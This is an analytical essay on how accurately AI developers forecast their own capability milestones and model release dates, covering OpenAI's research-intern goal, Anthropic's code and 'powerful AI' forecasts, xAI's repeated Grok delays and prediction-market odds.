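Developers can predict a model's loss very well from smaller training runs. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. But OpenAI added that some abilities remained hard to predict.

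Forecasting is difficult partly because small improvements in accuracy can greatly affect whether a model finishes a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 35% of the time, while one with 95% accuracy finishes it 60% of the time. If the milestone is finishing the task 50% of the time, a developer that expected 95% accuracy would forecast a comfortable pass, but a model with 93% accuracy would narrowly fail with 48%.

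Progress may also be uneven along the scale that forecasters use. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute time horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that extended a trend from the easier range into the harder one would forecast milestone dates that are too early.

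Developers now also train models after this first stage, for example by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. A forecast of loss doesn't capture what this later training adds. The GPT-4 results are more than three years old, and developers have good reason to keep newer forecasts secret. Outsiders would need those forecasts and the eventual results to know how precisely a developer can predict its next model.

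### What it can learn about rivals

A developer can test its rivals' public models as thoroughly as it likes and study how they work. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeated cycle in which one company makes an advance, then others identify what it did, reproduce it and catch up. They can speed this up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

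All of this depends on the rival having released something. A developer therefore knows least about a rival that has just made a discovery but not yet used it in a public model. The rival's pace is also most likely to differ from the developer's expectations at that point, so the false leads and lags in Moore and Healy's model could be largest then.

Other clues are less direct. A rival's job advertisements, and people hired away from it, can show what it is working on. Estimates of its chips and data centers give a rough limit on how large a model it can train, but don't show how well it will use that hardware. Leaks can give more direct information, though a developer may not know how far to trust them. In April, for example, an unnamed source said that OpenAI was finalizing a model like Mythos.

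Public comparisons have the same limitation. Epoch AI, a research organization, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That figure covers only released models. If closed developers held each model for four months before release and open-weight developers released theirs immediately, the real gap would be eight months.

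### Comparing an internal model with a public one

The delay before release can make a developer seem to be ahead of a rival even when it measures every model perfectly. Suppose two equally capable developers each hold new models for four months before releasing them. One compares its newest internal model with the other's newest public model, which is four months older. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the internal model's time horizon should be 2^(4 ÷ 3.6), or about 2.2, times as long as the public model's, even though the true ratio between the two companies is 1.

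The other developer can make the same comparison and get the same result, so both may believe they are four months ahead. The illusion grows as progress speeds up. The table shows the apparent ratio at the current doubling time and at a doubling time of seven months, which is close to the pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025.

| Months before release | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months | Ratio if they double every 7 months |
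|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

These calculations assume that the rival has just released its model. If the rival released it two months ago, after holding it for four months, the developer is comparing its newest work with a six-month-old model, and the ratio rises to 3.2.

The ratio of 2.2 is fairly robust as a measure of time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would put the ratio between about 2.0 and 2.4. The time horizons were much less certain, but an error that lengthened both models' horizons by the same proportion wouldn't affect the ratio. Fithian's results are a reason not to read the ratio as 2.2 times the ability, since doubling a time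 horizon is easier at some lengths than at others.

### How long do developers hold their models?

Four months is a plausible release lag, but public evidence is thin. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that company staff test and refine each model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for months before release. Amodei put Mythos's delay at four months. He also wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. If he meant the version released in June 2024, Anthropic had held it for roughly two to five months.

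Records of outside safety testing show only the minimum time a developer had a model before releasing it. Anthropic gave METR (2026) access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release, so Anthropic had the model for at least two weeks. It had also run enough of its own tests to send METR scores on 212 benchmarks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects testing periods like this for other models, but warns that companies often don't disclose them. It is also often unclear when a developer first "has" a model, because the developer may use early versions before training ends.

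Developers have reasons to release quickly, since they earn much of a model's revenue before competitors catch up. But safety problems can delay a release, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes. A company may also prefer to use a strong model for its own research instead of selling it to rivals. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* discusses deliberately keeping internal models far ahead of public ones, so that defenders against misuse have better AI than attackers. If developers adopted that policy, outsiders would find it even harder to judge their progress by their public models.

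A developer can correct for much of this, because it knows how long it holds its own models before release. It could compare only public models, or assume that its rivals' internal models are about as far ahead of their public ones as its own are. A developer that knows its rivals hold models back and ignores this is making an avoidable mistake, and making it consistently would count as bias. But even a careful developer has to guess how long a rival holds its models. If it assumes four months, it will overestimate the rival's progress by three months if the rival releases after one, and underestimate it by four months if the rival waits eight.

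## Do developers reach their own capability milestones on time?

Few of the forecasts AI developers have made about their own progress are clear enough to check, and the clearest come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI announced that it had met its research intern goal on time. Anthropic's chief executive forecast too early a date for AI to write most code. The target date for the company's most ambitious forecast is within months.

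### OpenAI's research intern

When OpenAI set its goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, Altman warned that the company might fail. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called them internal goals that OpenAI plans around, and said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in November 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that it is unclear how far the goals were predictions and how far they were just ambitious targets.

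A company can put more staff and computing power behind a target it is in danger of missing. Engadget reported that Altman described the two goals as the "core thrust of our research program". OpenAI could meet a public goal without forecasting well, just as the students met their deadlines but missed their own forecasts.

In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described OpenAI's requirement that an intern handle some tasks lasting a few days, so OpenAI didn't add it at the last minute. But OpenAI's definition of an intern is lenient. The tasks are well defined, a human steers and the work lasts days instead of months (Gear Live, 2026). The definition also sets no success rate, so a system that finished one such task in ten could arguably pass.

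OpenAI published several kinds of evidence with its announcement:

- By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June they had run for less time in total than people worked.
- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.
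- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.
- Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, according to an AI system that classified the results.

The first two figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much the agents achieve. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of combined running time, including agents that work in parallel or are started by other agents. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours adds 24 agent-hours even if three of them produce nothing useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nonetheless reported in Fortune that agents were producing more than three days of "research output" for each human day. The growth in experiments is also hard to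 interpret, since OpenAI's computing power grew significantly over the same period.

The success rates come closest to testing the goal. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and tasks lasting a few days are several times longer than that. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but it shows that "under human direction" is an important part of the definition.

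METR's tests provide some outside support. In November, METR reported a 27-hour time horizon, which is more than three eight-hour workdays, though only on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI therefore probably met its own definition on time. It didn't say when its models first met the definition, so they may have done so earlier than forecast, by an unknown amount.

OpenAI graded itself, and outsiders had no way to determine whether it had missed its goal. They could have checked the result if OpenAI had published a set of research tasks and a pass mark in October 2025. The 2028 goal has the same weakness. Kahn describes the full researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, but how much less is open to interpretation.

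### How much of the code does AI write?

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or between June and September (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. The forecast began with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own work, but many people took it to be about programming in general. It was also unclear which code would count. By the autumn of 2025 the answer depended heavily on the interpretation:

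- **All code everywhere:** The forecast was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that it hadn't come true across the industry. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which estimated that AI generated about 40% of code and graded the prediction F. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but 40% is a long way from 90%.
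- **Code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase:** The forecast was probably wrong. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50% in October, partly on the basis of private conversations with employees.
- **All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that people run once and discard:** Redwood Research thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure.
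- **Code on particular teams at Anthropic:** Some had reached about 90%, though Redwood Research believed they were a minority.

Amodei defended the forecast that October in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said that was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Articles then repeated the claim without that qualification. Redwood Research criticizes Amodei more for failing to correct the record than for making an aggressive forecast.

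In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at "more than 80%" in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If the share was below 90%, Amodei's forecast was still unmet 14 months after he made it, and the error is at least +8 months even when measured from the latest date he gave.

One such miss wouldn't prove that Amodei forecasts badly. Redwood Research suggests that a range of three to six months implies about a 65% chance of success within six months, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would miss such a deadline about a third of the time. Missing it by eight months or more is stronger evidence of poor forecasting. But AI's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from almost nothing to more than 80% in about 15 months, and someone who had dismissed the forecast entirely might have underestimated progress by more than Amodei overestimated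 it.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much faster a company works, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Developers could run millions of copies, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and each copy would work perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

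Anthropic expressed very different levels of confidence in this forecast. It wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but in the document it submitted, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post cited Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave a range of two, three or "maybe four years", with 70 to 80% confidence, which would mean between March 2027 and March 2029.

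Redwood Research tried to make the forecast testable. It proposed that powerful AI should be able to do three things with little or no human help:

1. Carry out AI research and development at least about as fast as people do now.
2. Do the remote scientific work of almost any single company or laboratory in most relevant fields.
3. Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

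Redwood Research will count the forecast as false if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. In November 2025, it estimated about a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

It also estimated the intermediate milestones Anthropic should expect, since Anthropic had published few of its own. It did this by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, to fit Anthropic's date. The task lengths below are for engineering tasks that models complete more than half of the time inside an AI company, and the speedups are for that company's research engineers.

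| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Day-long tasks; engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Two-week tasks; almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | Tasks of many months; about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI does essentially all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does essentially all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

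The public evidence suggests that progress is behind this schedule. Redwood Research guessed that a model's time horizon on a company's internal tasks is about half its horizon on METR's tasks. The 27 hours METR reported in November would then correspond to about 13.5 hours on internal tasks, or less than two workdays. The schedule called for many months by September. Redwood Research itself forecast that models would manage roughly day-long tasks by the end of the year. The conversion is rough, especially since METR has moved to harder tasks, and developers may have much better unreleased models.

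Anthropic does better on other measures. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The schedule required engineers to produce only 1.8 times as much that month. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower than four, and people may be poor judges of what they would have done without AI. Models have also outperformed skilled people on some narrow research tasks. Mythos Preview sped up code for training a small AI model about 52-fold, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

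The remaining gap is in judgment. Anthropic said in June that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. An AI that needs people to choose its goals can't do all of AI research. As of December 2026, the forecast could still come true, but that would require very fast progress in the next few months.

### Has Anthropic changed its mind?

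Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly the early-2027 forecast. Amodei's later statements are vaguer and point to later dates. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but might be considerably further off. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which implies mid-2027 to mid-2028.

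Both essays gave a wait of one or two years, although they were written five months apart. None of these passages says that the forecast has changed. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had earlier called the date a "slightly stale" company line that Anthropic might quietly drop.

However, the June range also fits entirely within the two to four years that Amodei gave in a talk in March 2025, so he has moved the date back only relative to Anthropic's blog post. If powerful AI arrived in March 2028, the talk's forecast would be right and the blog post's would be about a year too early.

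Press summaries can make the forecasts sound firmer than they were. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said the January essay expressed a strong belief that the country of geniuses would arrive "within a year or two". SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted a more cautious passage from the same essay, which said the critical period for building it was very likely to fall within the "next several years".

Scoring the forecast may become even harder if developers slow down on purpose. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and called for companies to slow the pace. He repeated the call in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. If a company reaches a milestone late because it chose safety over speed,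 the forecast error will be positive even though the company judged its technical progress correctly.

### Forecasts from Meta and xAI

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level software engineer. His forecast was probably too early. Redwood Research estimated that in October 2025 the best models could complete engineering tasks that take a person 1.5 hours inside an AI company about half the time. Most employers expect more than that from a mid-level engineer. Zuckerberg gave the same date for Meta and its rivals, so he wasn't claiming that Meta was ahead.

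Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in an April 2024 interview that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human the next year, or within two years. In June 2026 Amodei still described AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners as a future development. By that standard, Musk's forecast had missed even its later date, April 2026, by at least two months. But Musk was talking about AI in general, so the forecast is weak evidence of how he judges xAI.

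### Do the errors lean one way?

The table lists these forecasts along with one that Anthropic made in June 2026. Anthropic extrapolated the trend in time horizons and said that AI could become able that year to do tasks that take a skilled person days. METR's November results support this forecast.

| Made | Milestone | Forecast date | Outcome | Who graded it | Error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
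| April 2024, Musk | AI smarter than any human | 2025, or by April 2026 | Not met by June 2026, by Amodei's account | No agreed grader | At least +2 |
| January 2025, Zuckerberg | AI mid-level engineer at Meta and other companies | 2025 | Probably missed | No agreed grader | Probably positive |
| March 2025, Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | More than 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Anthropic, Redwood Research and the press | At least +8, if the share was below 90% |
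| March 2025, Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open | Redwood Research proposes a July 2027 test | Open |
| October 2025, OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI | Zero or negative |
| October 2025, OpenAI | Full AI researcher | March 2028 | Open | No grader named | Open |
| June 2026, Anthropic | Tasks that take a person days | 2026 | Met by November | METR | Zero or negative |

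In all three misses, developers expected the milestone too soon, as the planning fallacy predicts. But that is a small sample, and two of the three have no agreed grader. The two successes were more recent forecasts over shorter periods, and Anthropic said only that its milestone "could" be reached, based on a published trend. Whether a forecast succeeds may therefore depend as much on the type of forecast as on the company making it.

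The count will also change as the open forecasts come due. A forecast that comes true early can count as a success immediately, but one that will miss its deadline stays open until then. Buehler and colleagues' averages had a similar problem, because they left out students who still hadn't finished.

Outside forecasters made the opposite mistake over much of the same period, underestimating progress. In November 2025, Redwood Research extended METR's trend to a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that METR measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least six months early. In spring 2026, Redwood Research wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that progress had beaten its expectations. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, it had expected time horizons to be about four times as long as on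 METR's tasks. It now thought they were about 20 times as long. It raised its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved its forecasts earlier. One forecaster's median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Developers expected too much too soon, but some well-informed outsiders expected too little, so developers' optimism can't be explained by AI progress having disappointed everyone. However, the two groups were often forecasting different things.

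At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both happened, but a prediction recalled after it comes true is weaker evidence than one recorded at the time, because people are less likely to mention predictions that failed.

Critics can also be selective in how they report forecasts. Amodei said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*, a September 2025 article that graded the code forecast a failure, said he had predicted that this could happen in three.

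Redwood Research asks developers for more forecasts covering the next three to 12 months, with clear tests for whether they came true. It also worries that criticizing failed forecasts will discourage companies from making any. In its article, Redwood praises Amodei for making predictions at all, since a company that gives no dates can't be shown to be late.

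## Do models come out when developers say they will?

Release dates are easier to check than capability milestones, because people can disagree about whether a model performs at the level of an intern but not about whether customers can use it. However, developers choose when to release a model, often for reasons that have little to do with how good it is.

### A record of ten releases

The table below covers models that came out in 2025 or 2026, or should have. It follows four rules:

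- The promised date comes from the first public statement of a date or window by someone who speaks for the company. Leaks and anonymous sources don't count.
- The release date is the first day that ordinary customers could use the model in the form promised. Private testing doesn't count.
- The slip is the forecast error in months, counted from the last day of the window. A release inside the window scores zero. "Weeks" allows up to two months and "months" up to a year.
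- An unreleased model stays in the record, with its delay so far as a minimum. A cancelled model would rank as later than any that came out.

| Model | Date of statement | Promised | Released | Slip (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 3 | July 2024 | End of 2024 | February 17, 2025 | +1.6 |
| OpenAI, o3-mini | December 20, 2024 | End of January 2025 | January 31, 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | February 12, 2025 | "Weeks" | February 27, 2025 | 0 |
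| OpenAI, GPT-5 | February 12, 2025 | "Months" | August 7, 2025 | 0 |
| Baidu, ERNIE 4.5 (open weights) | February 14, 2025 | June 30, 2025 | June 30, 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI, open-weight model | March 31, 2025 | "Coming months" | August 5, 2025 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash (full release) | May 20, 2025 | Early June 2025 | June 17, 2025 | +0.2 |
| xAI, Grok 5 | 2025 | End of 2025 | Not out by December 7, 2026 | At least +11 |
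| xAI, Grok 4.5 | May 24, 2026 | Two to three weeks | July 8, 2026 | +0.8 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | May 28, 2026 | "Coming weeks" | June 9, 2026 | 0 |

Six of the ten models came out on time, and the median slip is zero. The mean slip is at least 1.4 months, but Grok 5 accounts for about four fifths of that.

OpenAI met all four of its dates, though three of them were vague. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) describes Altman's February roadmap for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Asked when the two models would arrive, Altman replied "weeks / months", according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). GPT-4.5 took 15 days and GPT-5 almost six months, but GPT-5 could have taken twice as long and still counted as on time. The roadmap also said that OpenAI would no longer release its o3 model separately, but OpenAI released it separately that April.

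A vague promise can hide a delay, as it did with OpenAI's open-weight model. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Altman said OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed more time for safety tests, and didn't know how much. The model came out on August 5 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), more than two weeks after the planned week but well within the "coming months" that Altman had first promised.

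In May 2026, Anthropic promised to bring models as capable as Mythos to all its customers within weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported the promise on May 28. Twelve days later, the company released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes as Anthropic's first Mythos-level model for general use.

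The Google and Baidu promises were easier to keep than most. Google had already released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash when it promised the full release. Baidu, a Chinese search company, had launched ERNIE 4.5 in March 2025, so by June it only had to let people download a finished model.

Two well-known cases have no score. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, first to June 2025 and then to "fall or later", but had never publicly committed to a date. Behemoth still hasn't come out. Press reports in early 2025 said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek wanted to release a model called R2 by May. DeepSeek hadn't committed to that date either, and its next major model was V4, in 2026.

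### Grok keeps arriving late

All three xAI models were late. The length of Grok 3's delay depends on what counts as a release. Subscribers could use it in February 2025, but Epoch AI's *Grok 3* gives the release date as April 9, when other developers could first build on it. Using the April date would double the delay to 3.3 months.

xAI missed a much shorter deadline with Grok 4.5. Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), a post on a shop's blog, reproduces Musk's announcement that the underlying model had finished training. Five weeks later Grok 4.5 was only entering private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its public launch on July 8, a little over six weeks after Musk's statement. It took about twice as long as the longest wait Musk had suggested.

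Musk has given at least four dates for Grok 5:

| When Musk or xAI gave the date | Expected release |
|---|---|
| 2025 | End of 2025 |
| Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| By August 2026 | Before the end of 2026 |
| November 10, 2026 | Perhaps two or three more months, so January or February 2027 |

The trade magazine R&D World reported the first date, and CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, reported the third. The others come from 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese technology press article that confirmed on December 7 that Grok 5 still wasn't out. In late 2025, the forecast release at the end of the first quarter was about four months away. A year later, Musk put the wait at two or three months, only one or two months less.

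Grok 5 may also be late partly because xAI decided to build a bigger model than the one it first set a date for. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. In April 2026 he said that xAI was training seven models at once, including one with six trillion parameters and another with ten trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. In August he announced a plan to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years.

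Musk also promised in June that new models "completely trained from scratch" would come out every month for the rest of 2026. By early December, more than five months later, at most three had come out (Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7), even if every numbered version counts as a new model. Grok 4.8 was still in testing.

### How much can ten releases show?

If these ten promises were random, independent draws from all the dated promises that AI developers make, there would be about a 98% chance that the true median slip lies between the second-smallest and second-largest values in the table, which are zero and 1.6 months. Even on these generous assumptions, the data don't show whether the industry is usually on time or usually six weeks late.

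The cases aren't a random sample, either. Journalists write more about famous delays than about on-time releases, which makes developers look worse, but the missing dates for Behemoth and R2 make them look better.

The scoring rules also miss early releases. GPT-4.5 might have been ready a month sooner than OpenAI expected, but the rules count any release within the promised "weeks" as zero slip. Dropping the four promises that gave only "weeks" or "months" leaves six releases with a median slip of half a month. With so few cases, the result depends about as much on the scoring rules as on the data.

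The difference between developers is clearer.

| Developer | Releases scored | Median slip (months) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 0 | All 0 |
| xAI | 3 | +1.6 | +0.8 to at least +11 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 | One release |
| Google | 1 | +0.2 | One release |
| Baidu | 1 | 0 | One release |

The three longest slips all belong to xAI. If the ten slips were distributed among developers at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 120. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was only apparent after looking at the results, but xAI probably misses its public dates by more than the other developers do.

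That doesn't necessarily mean xAI's private forecasts are worse, because a company can improve its record by waiting longer before it gives a date. Musk gives many dates in casual replies to strangers on the social network X, sometimes before a model has finished training. Anthropic gave its date for Fable 5 less than two weeks before the launch, when it had already built the model and was finishing the safeguards.

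### A late model isn't always a weak one

The date a model gained an ability matters most for telling whether developers misjudge their own progress. The release can come much later, for reasons unrelated to that ability.

Safety work is one reason releases are delayed. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general use. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the timing of Fable 5 was "very much due to" greater confidence in its safeguards. Using Fable 5's release to date Anthropic's progress would therefore give a date at least two months too late.

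Such delays could become more common. *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cites a November 2026 Axios report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' most advanced internal models were too powerful to release safely.

Governments can also interfere. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and on June 12 the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable the model for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments. The model was due to return on July 1 with its abilities unchanged.

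Computing capacity is harder to assess from outside. According to a SpaceX regulatory filing cited in 新智元's article, Colossus II, the data center training Grok 5, also supplies computing power to Anthropic under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. It's unclear whether this has slowed Grok 5, but if it has, xAI's lateness is partly due to a decision to rent its hardware to a rival.

Rewriting software can also delay a model. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI had rewritten the programs it uses to train and run its models, which Musk gave as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer. This was an error in forecasting how long xAI's own work would take, not how capable the model would be.

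Forecasts can also be unclear about which stage of the work they refer to. In mid-September, IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, reported that Musk had said Grok 4.8 would finish training that week. On November 10, Musk said the model had entered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The September forecast could have been right if Musk meant only the first stage of training, but it was at least seven weeks too early if he meant all of it.

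A model can also be released on time but fall short of what its developer expected. Two former OpenAI employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally intended the model it released as GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, but that it never showed a big enough improvement. The table counts GPT-4.5 as on time, even though OpenAI had, by the employees' account, badly overestimated what the model would be able to do.

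Behemoth's delay probably reflected the model's abilities. Fortune reported that engineers had struggled to improve it substantially, and suggested that Meta could release it sooner by accepting a weaker model. Most companies have to choose between releasing a model on time and releasing a better one later, and the release date only shows which they chose.

### Releases that competitors moved

A developer can change a release date in response to a rival without changing the model. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model impressed the industry, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His post is good evidence that a competitor affected OpenAI's plans, but it doesn't show which dates moved. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had already promised that model for the end of January.

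OpenAI faced similar pressure in December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 had done well, and Altman declared an internal "code red" to focus staff on ChatGPT. Press reports said that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2, which came out on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra effort had helped but wasn't why the model came out that week. Outsiders can't tell whether the release was moved up, because OpenAI never published the original date.

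Competition can also delay a release. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and kept it private, partly because it worried about setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

This kind of restraint may have become rarer. *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, an issue of the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were far enough ahead to spend a long time preparing finished models for release. It suggests that new competitors, including xAI and DeepSeek, could end the practice of "sitting on unreleased models". Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold Mythos back from general use is an exception.

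Developers' forecasts of their own releases and of their rivals' releases are both harder to score when companies time launches in response to each other. Suppose a developer expects to release a model in June, but a rival's launch pushes it to release in May. Its forecast was a month too late, although its engineers may have judged the work perfectly. If the rival had also forecast June, its forecast would be a month too late because of its own launch. A difference between developers' errors about their own release dates and their errors about rivals' dates could therefore come partly from companies reacting to each other.

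### What did traders expect?

Developers seldom say publicly when a rival will release a model, so there are no such forecasts to compare with the ones they make about their own releases. Prediction markets provide outsiders' forecasts instead. On Polymarket, the best-known one, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of nine cents means traders collectively put the chance at about 9%.

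One contract would pay out if Grok 5 was released by June 30, 2026. Orrery's *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?*, which tracks the contract, showed a price of nine cents in late April. Polymarket's *Grok 5 released by...?* showed 11% in mid-May. The rules, which were clearer than most company announcements, required public access to a product named Grok 5. An open trial version would count, but a closed one wouldn't.

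The traders were right to doubt that Grok 5 was close, but xAI had already missed two dates by April, so they needed no special insight. Their price shows that they didn't expect xAI to finish within three months of its first-quarter target. Measuring how much they trusted that target when Musk announced it would require prices from late 2025. One correct forecast is also little evidence that the traders are accurate in general. If their prices are accurate, events priced at 9% should happen about one time in eleven, and checking that would take dozens of contracts.

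The market was also small, with about $47,000 traded on the June date by mid-May. Trades listed on the data site Struct show the price of a "yes" falling from 29 cents to 10 cents in about 15 hours, on trades of less than $65 each. One person with a few hundred dollars might have been able to move the price considerably, so the difference between 9% and 11% means very little.

When traders can bet on several release deadlines for the same model, their prices give a forecast for each period between deadlines. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reported that in mid-April, traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce GPT-5.5 by April 23 at 64%, and by April 30 at 89%, which left 25% for April 24 to 30. After a leak from OpenAI's coding tool suggested that the model was close, the two prices rose to 93% and 98.9%, leaving about 6% for that week.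 A developer could read the same prices, so its forecasts of a rival's next release should be at least this good a few days ahead, but the prices are much less informative about releases a year away.

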